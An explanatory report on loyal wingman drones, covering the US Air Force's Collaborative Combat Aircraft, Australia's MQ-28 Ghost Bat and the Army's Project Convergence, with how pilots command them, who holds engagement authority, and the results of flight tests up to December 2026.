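# Loyal wingman trials: what Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Ghost Bat and Project Convergence show about human-commanded teams

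## What is a loyal wingman, and who is building one?

A loyal wingman is an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies crewed aircraft and carries out tasks their crews assign. The name comes from fighter aviation, where a wingman flies beside the leader of a formation and supports the leader's attack. The US Air Force calls its version a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA, and the term is now also used for similar aircraft elsewhere, including Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat. Armies are trying a similar arrangement on the ground, with soldiers directing robots and small drones, and the US Army does some of this work at a series of exercises called Project Convergence. Crewed-uncrewed teaming, or "manned-unmanned teaming" in older texts, is the general term for people in one vehicle directing other vehicles that have nobody aboard.

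Older military drones need far more attention from their operators than loyal wingmen do. A crew on the ground steers an MQ-9 Reaper and aims its camera over a satellite link for most of its mission. A fighter pilot cannot do that while flying another aircraft, so a loyal wingman has to fly itself. *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a 2024 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these aircraft as able to follow orders and take part in complex missions, including combat, without step-by-step instructions.

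A loyal wingman differs from a missile in that it can wait or turn around on a new order, and can land and fly again. Missiles also fly themselves, and heat-seeking ones have homed on their targets without help since the 1950s, but someone decides a missile's task before launch, and it does not come back. A loyal wingman carries missiles of its own. The difference in reuse is a matter of degree. The Australian Government's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026), a ten-year spending plan, lists the Ghost Bat among "low-cost, expendable" aircraft, which suggests that commanders would accept losing some.

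### From an order to a shot

Suppose the pilot of an F-35 fighter has two loyal wingmen, each carrying an AIM-120, an American radar-guided air-to-air missile. It is designed for combat beyond visual range, where only sensors can detect opponents. The pilot orders the wingmen to patrol a block of sky fifty kilometres ahead.

Two kinds of software carry out that order. Flight autonomy keeps each aircraft flying safely by handling takeoff and landing, holding a course and correcting for gusts. Mission autonomy turns "patrol here" into tactics and manoeuvres. It divides the block between the two aircraft, sets the pattern each one flies and points their radars. An aircraft with good flight autonomy and poor mission autonomy would reach the patrol area but be of little use there.

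Another aircraft now enters the block. The response follows the six steps of an attack, known as the engagement chain. The radar on the left-hand wingman picks up a contact (find). Further readings establish where it is and what it is, in this case a hostile fighter (fix). The radar follows it as it turns (track). A person or software chooses a weapon, here the missile on the right-hand wingman, which is closer (target). That wingman fires the missile (engage). The sensors then show whether it hit, and if it missed, the process starts again (assess). Several aircraft can share these steps. When a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone in December 2025, a crewed F/A-18F Super Hornet supplied the targeting data, according to *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026).

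Engagement authority is the right to decide whether to shoot at a given target, and in the example it matters between "target" and "engage". With a human in the loop, the wingman reports the hostile fighter and fires only after the pilot approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the wingman can fire by itself at a contact that meets preset conditions, while the pilot watches and can stop it. The difference may not show until the pilot is busy or an enemy jams the radio link. A wingman that needs approval then holds its fire, perhaps until the hostile fighter has fired, while one that doesn't need it may shoot with nobody able to stop it.

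An aircraft's ability to fly and manoeuvre by itself is therefore separate from its authority to fire by itself. The wingmen in the example could run every step from "find" to "target" without help and still have no authority to engage. CSIS noted that once the rest of the autonomy works, letting the aircraft choose targets might take only a minor software update, although winning approval for it inside the Pentagon would be a large undertaking.

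### Why air forces want them

The American case for loyal wingmen begins with a shrinking, aging fighter fleet. General Mark Kelly, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, said in 2021 that the existing fleet would not succeed in plausible wars with China over Taiwan. CSIS also cited the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, which found that by 2022 the Air Force fleet was less than half its 1990 size and roughly 80 percent of the fighters had outlived their design lives.

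New crewed fighters are a slow and expensive remedy. The Pentagon has recently paid $80–110 million for each F-35 and received it two to three years after ordering. In 1985 Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, observed that every generation of American fighters costs far more than the last. Over a century of data, the average rise is more than tenfold every twenty years. An aircraft without a pilot needs no life support, displays or ejection seat, and it can use a cheaper engine if the air force does not expect it to last for decades.

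None of this guarantees a cheap aircraft. The Global Hawk, an uncrewed American spy plane, can cost $130 million or more, mostly because of its sensors and the small number built. One research project that led to CCA aimed for $3 million an aircraft, but by 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, was estimating $25–30 million, about the price of a Reaper. The Air Force compares the CCA with the F-35, which costs far more.

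A service that buys loyal wingmen hopes to get more missiles and sensors for each pilot. Australia has published the clearest targets. In the Australian Government's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, set out a goal of at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, with each Ghost Bat costing 10 percent as much as a crewed one. If both goals are met, three Ghost Bats would add 30 percent to the price of the fighter they accompany. The internal bay planned for the next version of the Ghost Bat has room for only one missile of AIM-120 size, so three of them would add three missiles, plus whatever they carry outside. They could also observe from three more positions, and an enemy would have three more aircraft to deal with. Conroy pointed out that an opponent who sees a Ghost Bat will not know whether it is armed or only sensing.

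Loyal wingmen are also meant to reduce the risk to crews. In the example above, the wingmen meet the hostile fighter first, so if it shoots first, the pilot loses an uncrewed aircraft. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, Australia's Chief of Air Force, said he expected the Ghost Bat to improve the survivability and lethality of crewed aircraft and provide "combat mass". Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs fighter purchasing for the US Air Force, gave a nearly identical list for CCA: reach, survivability and mass. Both men were announcing orders at the time and describing what they hoped to buy.

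### The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft

CCA grew out of about a decade of research. CSIS counts six earlier projects, among them Air Combat Evolution, which developed software for dogfighting in simulation and then in modified F-16s, and Skyborg, an Air Force laboratory program for cheap autonomous aircraft. In April 2024 the Air Force picked two companies to build and fly prototypes. General Atomics, the maker of the Reaper, built the YFQ-42A, and Anduril, a younger company backed by venture capital, built the YFQ-44A.

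The Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft on 17 June 2026 and dropped the Y, which marks a prototype, from their designations, making them the FQ-42A and FQ-44A. Before the award, it had reopened the competition to the three companies that lost in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The price is classified. Helfrich said only that the program was meeting or beating its ceiling of one-third of the cost of an F-35, or roughly $30 million an aircraft.

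The Air Force buys the mission autonomy separately so that it can change the software without redesigning the aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* reports that Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace will compete through two six-month rounds, and that the Air Force will choose one main supplier by summer 2027. The Air Force has thus committed to two airframes about a year before it will know whose software will determine their tactics.

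The planned fleet has grown quickly. In 2024 Kendall spoke of just over 100 aircraft delivered or on order by late 2029. The June 2026 contracts are meant to produce at least 150 by the end of the decade. Three months later the plan was at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*), and the Air Force has long talked of an eventual 1,000. Going from 150 to 500 in two or three years would mean building well over a hundred aircraft a year. For comparison, CSIS put the capacity of the whole F-35 production line at about 150 a year. Some of the 500 may come from a second increment, for which the Air Force was still settling its requirements in June. Other companies want that work, and Northrop Grumman has already flown a candidate for future orders (Rogoway, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*).

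At the start of December 2026, the program is between testing and service. The Air Force received an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in September, according to *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* (Singsit, 2026). *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the type was by then flying with crewed fighters but had not yet begun real teaming trials. Both designs have now fired an AIM-120 and are due at an exercise called Emerald Flag in December, according to *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Air Force has asked Congress for $996.5 million to start buying the aircraft in fiscal 2027, plus $150 million in advance procurement. Helfrich said in June that the Air Force would order the first production lot once that budget was approved.

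### Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat

Boeing's Australian arm developed the Ghost Bat, originally called the "Loyal Wingman", with the Royal Australian Air Force. It flew in 2021, and ministers describe it as the first combat aircraft designed and built in Australia in half a century. The government had put A$1 billion into development by mid-2025, according to the Australian Government's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025).

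On 9 December 2025, the Australian Government's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025) announced about A$1.4 billion to move from prototypes to a working fleet. The money covers six operational Block 2 aircraft and a prototype of an improved Block 3, along with sensors, command systems and ground infrastructure. Eight Block 1 test aircraft already existed, and the air force had ordered three Block 2s in February 2024. Arthur reported that the new order should give Australia ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028, but the total reaches ten only if the Block 3 prototype is included.

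He also put the contract for the seven new aircraft at A$754 million, or US$534 million. That is about US$76 million each, not far below the least the Pentagon pays for an F-35. This figure is a poor guide to the eventual price because the contract also covers design work and support. Still, the goal of 10 percent is a long way off, and Conroy tied it to larger orders from Australia and export customers.

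Most of the money planned for larger orders has not yet been approved. The April 2026 investment program sets aside A$6.1–8.1 billion over ten years for uncrewed air systems and lists "scaling" the Ghost Bat first, but only A$1.1 billion of that had approval. Janes (2026) reported from the Berlin air show that Boeing and the German company Rheinmetall offered Germany the Block 3 in June, with a 25 percent larger wing and the first aircraft due in 2027. Most recently, Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026) reported on 1 December that the aircraft had dropped its first bomb.

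### The US Army's Project Convergence

Project Convergence is a series of exercises that the US Army began in 2020 to test whether sensors, networks and weapons that were never designed for one another could work as one force. It has no unit price or fleet plan, and its equipment and locations change from one event to the next. *Project Convergence to plant a flag in the Pacific* (Judson, 2024) described plans for experiments from Hawaii to Guam, down the island chain off the Asian coast and into Australia.

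Project Convergence has included work on human-machine integration, the Army's term for units that mix soldiers with robots and drones. But the main product of its latest large event, Capstone 6, held in the Mojave Desert in the summer of 2026, was a computer network. The Army tested its Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) system there and afterwards moved to extend it across the force (Quinn, *Army Eyes Broad NGC2 Rollout After Successful Prototype Campaign*, 2026). By September, the III Armored Corps at Fort Hood, Texas, had begun to replace its older network with the new one (DefenseScoop, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026).

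## How does a crew direct an uncrewed partner?

A fighter crew directs its loyal wingman by sending orders, not with a stick and throttle, and software aboard the wingman determines how to carry them out. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a 2026 US Air Force briefing, describes the aircraft as "battle managed" in teams rather than "flown".

The pilot picks an order such as "patrol here" on a tablet, and a radio data link carries it to the wingman. The mission autonomy turns the order into tactics and passes the resulting headings, heights and speeds to the flight autonomy, which moves the throttle and control surfaces.

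Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, where operational airmen rather than test pilots try out CCA prototypes. At a February 2026 panel, transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), he called the mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat".

The wingman reports back over the same link. The pilot first needs to know that it received the order and is doing what the pilot meant, which Jensen regards as the start of trust, and then where it is and what it has found. In a May 2026 test, a drone sent an F-35 pilot its location, altitude and velocity, as well as its responses to orders, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. The drone also passed on tracks from ADS-B, the signal airliners use to broadcast their positions.

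### From "turn left" to "attack that target"

Orders differ in how much they leave to the wingman. These examples run from the least to the most.

| Order | What the pilot decides | What the software works out |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn left" | Direction and moment of the turn | Bank angle, throttle and control surfaces |
| "Go to this point" | Destination | Route, height and speed |
| "Fly formation off me" | Which aircraft to follow | Constant small corrections to hold position |
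| "Patrol this block" | Area and purpose | Flight pattern, spacing between wingmen, use of radar |
| "Attack that target" | Target | Approach, timing and position for a shot |

Turns and simple routes need little beyond flight autonomy. Formation flying is also well established. An Air Force official quoted by the defence news site TWZ described it as one easy instruction, with the formation's details already set. Patrols and attacks depend on the mission autonomy and give it more room to act in ways the pilot did not expect.

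High-level orders take less of the pilot's attention and work better when the link breaks. If jamming starts just after the order, a wingman told to "patrol this block" can keep patrolling, while one told to "turn left" can only finish the turn and then follow whatever instructions planners gave it for a lost link.

Pilots will only give such orders if they trust the software. Colonel Helfrich, the Air Force's head of fighter purchasing, said that when pilots first tried the controls, they wanted to see all the data and direct every small action. After watching the software do a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked for less information and gave orders that he compared to plays, the rehearsed moves of a sports team. He gave no measurements of this change, which he said happened especially when pilots had demanding work of their own.

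A play can be fairly simple because its designers write it in advance. Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, said in January 2025 that the service had expected to need very complex algorithms. Tests and simulations had instead pointed to "simple autonomy, simple algorithms" and a little AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. But Jensen eventually wants software as good as a highly proficient fighter pilot. For now, his unit treats it like a student, checking first that it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft. A few reliable plays may be enough for a patrol, but they will help less when an enemy does something that none of them covers.

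### Running one company's software on another's aircraft

Mission autonomy and flight autonomy can come from different companies, so they need a common standard for exchanging instructions. The government owns that standard, which is called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, every compliant aircraft must have flight autonomy, and all compliant mission autonomy must be able to connect to it. When an operator orders a takeoff, the mission software passes the order through the standard interface, and the aircraft's flight software carries it out. A programmer can therefore write a patrol tactic without knowing how a particular aircraft moves its control surfaces.

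The standard also makes updates safer, because developers can add new tactics without changing the flight-critical software. The Air Force published the standard in July 2026, so companies outside the program can now write software for it (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*).

Flight tests in February 2026 gave the first good evidence that the interface works. Collins Aerospace's mission autonomy software, Sidekick, carried out a ground operator's orders for more than four hours aboard General Atomics' YFQ-42A, as reported in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). Later that month, Anduril's YFQ-44A completed a set of test tasks using Shield AI's Hivemind software, then switched in mid-air to Anduril's own software, Lattice, and repeated them.

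Ben Bradley of Shield AI said that Hivemind flew the General Atomics CCA only in simulation, because there was no time to flight-test it on both aircraft, and that fitting the software to a new type of aircraft takes weeks. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the government's page on the standard, promises swaps "in hours rather than months". The two figures are compatible if the first installation takes weeks and later changes take hours.

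The Air Force is due to review the three competitors, Anduril, Shield AI and Collins, for the first time in about mid-December 2026, six months after the awards, and to make its final choice by summer 2027. Anduril joined late, and in February the Air Force was not considering its Lattice software for the first batch of CCAs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

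The other companies can still win work after 2027. Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* reports that the Air Force can license software from a pool of six companies at any time over six years. The other three are General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets the needs of the airmen who use it and reflects their feedback.

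### Tablets in the cockpit

F-22 pilots will probably be the first to direct CCAs from the air, and they will use a tablet. The Air Force's fiscal 2026 budget request included 142 tablets with cables, roughly one for each combat-ready F-22. Each set came to about $86,000, according to TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft*.

Raytheon engineers told TWZ in 2022 that handing the pilot a tablet was faster and easier than adding controls to the cockpit's own displays, particularly for tests. Adding those controls would require changes to the operational flight program, the software that runs a fighter's avionics and connects it to its weapons.

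But a tablet gives the pilot one more thing to look at. Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, tried one in a jet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and think about a second aircraft. His company sells the drones, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problem. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, said a tablet might be the fastest way to begin experimenting but "may not be the end state".

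The Mitchell Institute's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022) called for putting the controls in the aircraft itself, fully integrated with the operational flight program. Voice control is another possibility. Steve Fino, a Raytheon engineer and former F-15 pilot, pointed out that fighter pilots already speak to their wingmen in a fixed vocabulary from a tactics manual, which makes speech recognition easier. He conceded that an excited pilot in a dogfight may not use the exact words.

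General Atomics and its partners have tried tablets in three tests with an MQ-20 Avenger, an older jet drone that has served for more than five years as a surrogate, or stand-in, for future aircraft. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot over Nevada directed an MQ-20 in flight through new radios and data links. The companies paid for that test themselves, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025).

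In a test at Edwards Air Force Base in California, announced in February 2026, an F-22 pilot changed an MQ-20's waypoints, told it to manoeuvre, set it to fly a combat air patrol and gave it an airborne threat to engage (General Atomics, *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*, 2026). The pilot used Bashi, another tablet interface. Helfrich said that month that a recent F-22 demonstration with a surrogate had used the exact equipment the Air Force will field.

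The F-35 test in May 2026 was less demanding for the pilot because the F-35 was on the ground while the MQ-20 flew. The pilot sent orders from a tablet in the cockpit through a satellite in low orbit, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026). The test showed that an F-35 can exchange orders and reports with a drone beyond the horizon. It could not show whether the pilot of a single-seat fighter can handle a tablet while flying, which was Atwood's complaint. The company's announcements of the three tests give no figures for delays, lost messages or mistaken orders.

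### Control from the ground

An operator on the ground can send the same kinds of orders without also flying a fighter. Unlike a Reaper's crew, the operator does not steer the uncrewed aircraft.

The Air Force wants ground equipment that it can move quickly. In a Pacific war it plans to scatter its forces among many bases, and a CCA at a small airfield would need someone on site or connected remotely to launch and direct it. The Portable Command and Control Enclave, or C2E, is hardware and software for that job. On 5–7 August 2026, five companies set up prototypes outdoors at an Air National Guard base in Springfield, Ohio. Coffman reports in *178th Wing hosts CCA C2E demonstration, accelerates next-generation capabilities* that officials chose an open site because airmen will not use the equipment "behind closed doors or in a vault".

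The evaluators measured the weight and packed size of the five prototype ground stations, and how long each took to power on, connect and send a command. The trial also exposed them to rain, which a laboratory test would not have done. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Tests Ground Stations for Commanding CCAs, Eyes Contract Next Summer* reports that operators asked for changes to the packing, setup and connectivity, but the Air Force withheld details. The article does not report that any of the prototypes had controlled a CCA in flight. Tests of cloud software will run through spring 2027, and early that summer the Air Force plans to pick a company to integrate the system.

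Anduril said in April 2026 that it had used Menace-T, a portable system made up of two cases and a rugged laptop, to load a mission into a YFQ-44A CCA, start its taxi and takeoff, and give it tasks in flight.

### Who should command the wingmen?

A fighter pilot, a controller in a radar aircraft and an officer in a command centre could all send orders to the same wingman. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* (2024) describes the choice as a trade-off. Someone close to the fight can react faster to sudden changes, while someone with a view of the whole campaign can send aircraft where they matter most.

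The case for having a pilot direct the CCAs is strongest when a fight changes quickly. In a CSIS scenario, two F-35s, each with four CCAs, meet more enemy fighters than expected. The flight leader orders the CCAs to jam and harass the enemy while the F-35s pull back and regroup. A distant commander might not understand the danger in time to give that order.

Kunkel also said of the communications link that, with a person in an aircraft next to the drone, "the chances of it getting cut off are less, we think". Physics supports this, because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. With the same transmitter and antennas, a signal from 50 kilometres away arrives 400 times stronger than one from 1,000 kilometres away, so a jammer in the same place needs 400 times the power to drown it out. But Kunkel was giving the Air Force's expectation rather than a test result.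 The advantage also shrinks if the orders travel by satellite, as they did in the F-35 test, and the enemy can still cut the link by shooting down the pilot's aircraft.

Commanders at a command centre can know of threats that a pilot cannot see. In another CSIS example, F-35s and CCAs are hunting enemy aircraft when a command post learns that enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The commander sends the CCAs to protect it and leaves the F-35s to continue at greater risk. CSIS also favours central command for planned strikes on supply lines, which depend more on coordination than on one pilot's reactions. In such a strike, CCAs might escort a salvo of cruise missiles fired from land and sea.

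An airborne controller is a compromise between a fighter pilot and a command centre. A radar aircraft such as the E-7, from which Australian operators have directed Ghost Bats, can detect targets farther away than a fighter can and is closer to the action than most command centres, and its controllers don't have to fly it. Lockheed Martin tried a version of this in 2024, when a battle manager in the back seat of one jet directed AI-flown L-29s in a mock air-to-air mission, as TWZ reported. But radar aircraft are few, large and valuable, so an enemy will try hard to destroy them or drive them away.

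The Air Force plans to use all three. Under its 2026 briefing, maintenance staff would launch the aircraft, air traffic controllers or monitored software would handle them near the airfield, several kinds of aircraft would share tactical command, and command centres would track them worldwide. Jensen expects that dozens of people may deal with one CCA over a day. General Kenneth Wilsbach said before becoming Air Force chief of staff that CCAs would probably have their own squadrons, separate from fighter squadrons, according to DefenseScoop's *Wilsbach* (2025). They may also fly from different bases than the fighters, so a pilot might first meet the wingmen in the air.

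The hard part of this plan is deciding who gets an aircraft when two commanders want it. An Air Force spokesperson said that C2E will let "the right operator, with the right permissions" operate a CCA. Permissions can keep out unauthorised operators, but they do not settle whether a command centre should take wingmen from a pilot who is relying on them. The pilot has the better claim once shooting is imminent, because a handover then could leave the fighter exposed and the wingmen without useful orders. There is less reason to leave the choice to the pilot before and after the fight.

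### One patrol, order by order

This mission is fictional, but its orders and handovers come from the tests and plans already described. Before takeoff, planners give two wingmen a patrol area, boundaries, a minimum fuel level and instructions to follow if they lose the link.

A ground operator at a small airfield sends the command "Take off and go to the meeting point" from a laptop. The mission autonomy chooses a route within the boundaries, and the flight autonomy taxis the aircraft, takes off and follows the route. The operator sees both aircraft arrive and hands control of them to an F-35 pilot from another base.

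An F-35 pilot orders two uncrewed wingmen to "fly formation off me," and a tablet shows the pilot that both have accepted. The wingmen then follow at preset distances while the pilot attends to the fighter.

**"Patrol this block."** The pilot marks an area ahead on the tablet, and the wingmen leave the formation to search it.

**"Move to this point."** Another friendly flight needs part of the block, so the pilot gives one wingman a new waypoint. This is a lower-level order, and the pilot has to check that the rest of the block is still covered.

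**"Identify that contact."** One wingman's radar has picked up an aircraft. The software moves that wingman to get a better reading and keeps the other on patrol. The report gives the aircraft's position and speed and identifies it as a hostile fighter.

When given the command "Attack that target," the software moves the better-placed wingman into position for a shot, but current Pentagon guidance still requires a human pilot to authorize the engagement, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

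The hostile fighter is gone and the F-35 is short of fuel, so its pilot hands the wingmen to a controller in an E-7. The controller sends them back to the block with the order "Resume the patrol." They need no new instructions about how to patrol it.

The controller gives the last order, "Return to base," when the wingmen approach their fuel limit. The ground operator then takes over and monitors the landing.

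The crew then has to find out why the wingmen behaved as they did. A pilot can ask a human wingman why they turned late, but after early tests of mission autonomy, engineers had to search through code to find the reason. Jensen wants to put such questions to a large language model, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory is working with his unit on an AI debriefing assistant called ARCADE. He hopes a supplier will eventually be able to correct a tactic overnight, in time to fly it the next morning.

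## What have the US Air Force's prototypes shown in flight?

By early December 2026, the US Air Force's prototypes had taken off and landed by themselves, carried out orders using mission software from three companies, fired two missiles and flown tactics in formation. Only one known test, in early October 2026, had the pilot of a crewed fighter give orders to a prototype. The flights therefore provide more evidence about the aircraft and their software than about how well a pilot and a CCA fight together.

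| Date | Event | Evidence mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | First flight of the YFQ-42A | Aircraft |
| October 2025 | First flight of the YFQ-44A | Aircraft |
| February 2026 | First flights with separate mission software | Software |
| April 2026 | Crash of a YFQ-42A | Aircraft |
| April 2026 | Operational airmen run the YFQ-44A at Edwards | Ground crews and procedures |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A fires an AIM-120 | Aircraft and software |
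| July 2026 | Exercise with both types at Creech | Ground crews and procedures |
| October 2026 | F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A | Human-machine team |
| November 2026 | CCAs fly air combat tactics in formation | Software |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A fires an AIM-120 from its weapons bay | Aircraft |
| December 2026 | Both types fly to Florida for Emerald Flag | Human-machine team (no results yet) |

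### First flights and first mission software

General Atomics' YFQ-42A flew first, in August 2025. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*, the flights were to help evaluate its airworthiness, flight autonomy and mission system integration. Aeronautics Magazine reported that Anduril's YFQ-44A followed at the end of October with a fully autonomous takeoff and landing. Anduril said in a statement reproduced by MilitaryLeak (2026) that this was 556 days after the Air Force selected the company.

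Takeoffs and landings test flight autonomy but not tactics. Mission autonomy tests began in February 2026, when Collins Aerospace's software flew the YFQ-42A on a ground operator's orders and the YFQ-44A switched between Shield AI's software and Anduril's own.

The February flights tested more than whether the software could hold the aircraft steady. The engineers' test cards, which set out in advance what the aircraft should do, represented manoeuvres and decisions from future missions, according to Calibre Defence's *Anduril's YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI*. Shield AI's Hivemind accepted updates during the mission and carried out some initial behaviours, Zona Militar reported. Shield AI announced in *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) that the software had completed every required test point.

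A perfect score on test cards is good evidence that the software can direct the aircraft, but weak evidence about the quality of its tactics, because completing set tasks doesn't test the software against an enemy pilot trying to outwit it. Anduril presented the flight as preparation for a next phase of detailed missions, weapons, flights by several aircraft and work with crewed fighters.

Calibre Defence also wrote that the YFQ-42A had flown in formation with crewed jets by then. This is doubtful, because D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026) dates the first flights of crewed fighters beside either prototype to the following summer.

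### The April crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. The company and the Air Force reviewed the crash and attributed it to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). General Atomics changed the software, and YFQ-42A flights resumed on 21 May.

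The autopilot is part of the flight autonomy, so the crash is not evidence against the mission software from Collins or Shield AI. General Atomics designed this autopilot specifically for the CCA. Its president, David Alexander, explained why in an interview for Trimble's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026). The company's standard autopilot has flown 9.3 million hours, but on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. A fighter-like drone turns sharply, so its autopilot must keep it from turning hard enough to damage itself. The limits have to change with speed, because the lift from a wing held at a given angle quadruples when speed doubles.

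Trimble describes the new software as a non-linear inversion autopilot. Software of this kind contains a mathematical model of the aircraft and works through it backwards. An ordinary flight model starts with the positions of the control surfaces and predicts how the aircraft will move. An inversion autopilot starts with the movement it needs and calculates the surface positions that should produce it. For raising or lowering the nose, a simplified version is:

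*surface movement = (change in rotation wanted − change that would happen anyway) ÷ (change produced by each degree of surface movement)*

Weight and centre of gravity affect both the top and the bottom of this fraction. If the centre of gravity is farther back than the software assumes, the nose will respond more sharply than expected. The autopilot measures the aircraft's response and corrects it many times a second. These corrections can hide a small error but may not be enough for a large one. General Atomics and the Air Force did not explain how big the error was or how it brought the aircraft down.

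Alexander said that the new autopilot had only "like 43 flights" behind it. One loss in about 43 flights is too small a sample to give a useful loss rate. If every flight carried the same risk, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from less than one loss in a thousand flights to about one in eight. The correction also changed the software, so the old rate may no longer apply. The crash shows that General Atomics' long record with slower drones did not carry over to this one.

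Colonel Helfrich called the episode "failing forward" and pointed out that the program continued while the YFQ-42A was grounded. Anduril's aircraft kept flying because it has different flight software, which is a benefit of buying two designs. Having two designs would not help if the fault lay in mission autonomy software that both shared, and the Air Force intends to choose one main supplier for that software.

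### Airmen take over at Edwards

Operational airmen ran their first CCA exercise during the same pause. The squadron-sized Experimental Operations Unit, based at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, flew the YFQ-44A on a series of sorties at Edwards Air Force Base in California. These experiments began ahead of schedule. In February, the Air Force had expected to start them in the summer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* (2026).

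The unit exists to work out how to use CCAs in combat before the Air Force has large numbers of them. Operational crews usually write tactics for an aircraft after test pilots and engineers have established what it can do, but here the two groups worked together. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) describes work on procedures for deploying the aircraft and keeping it flying in places an enemy could threaten. Airmen maintained the YFQ-44A alongside Anduril's technicians and checked an inert weapon before flight. The base also had to coordinate radio frequencies so that the aircraft's links would not interfere with other users.

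The exercise showed that people other than test pilots could operate the aircraft. The manufacturer's staff were there to help, as they would be for most new aircraft, so it is harder to judge how well the operators would manage alone. The Air Force did not publish how many sorties it planned or flew, how often equipment failed or how long repairs took. Those figures would be more useful than the announcement's general praise, because a commander at a small Pacific airfield needs to know how many aircraft will be ready each morning.

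Helfrich defended the early start by saying that an "85% solution" in an airman's hands today is better than a perfect one that never arrives. That is a sensible reason to begin experiments if there is still time to change the product in response to airmen's complaints, but it offers little help in deciding which 15 percent the Air Force could safely do without.

### The first missile

In July 2026, the YFQ-44A became the first American CCA to fire an air-to-air missile. The Air Force had been preparing for the shot since February, when Breaking Defense's *Air Force flight tests drone wingman carrying (inert) weapons* (2026) reported that the aircraft was flying with an inert missile under its wing. The first flights tested how the aircraft handled with the extra load. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that engineers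 then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon in simulation and checked that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands exactly.

Mark Shushnar, who runs Anduril's combat aircraft business, described the firing in Trevithick's *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026). The YFQ-44A took off from Edwards, and Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, a running record of the target's position and movement. An operator ordered the aircraft to attack, and it fired the AIM-120.

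The human operator chose to attack, and the aircraft handled the firing. The operator was not in a fighter, since no crewed fighter directed a CCA until October. Neither Anduril nor the Air Force said where the operator was or where the track came from when they announced the test. The track's source matters because finding and identifying an enemy aircraft is often the hardest part of a fight beyond visual range. If the track came from outside the aircraft, the test covered only the later steps of the engagement.

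The aircraft launched a real AIM-120 missile at a target that existed only as data. An AIM-120 flies most of the way on target information from the launching aircraft, then switches on its own radar for the final approach. With no physical target, that radar had nothing to detect. This was a reasonable way to begin, because the missile has been in service since the early 1990s and the Air Force needed to learn whether the new aircraft could release it safely and give it the right instructions.

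But a test against a digital target cannot show whether a CCA's own data would be accurate enough to guide a missile to a manoeuvring aircraft. Turkey's Kizilelma drone and Australia's Ghost Bat had both fired at physical target drones in December 2025. General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's most important weapons programs, said the American test showed that CCAs could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The Air Force also says a human will decide on every weapon release.

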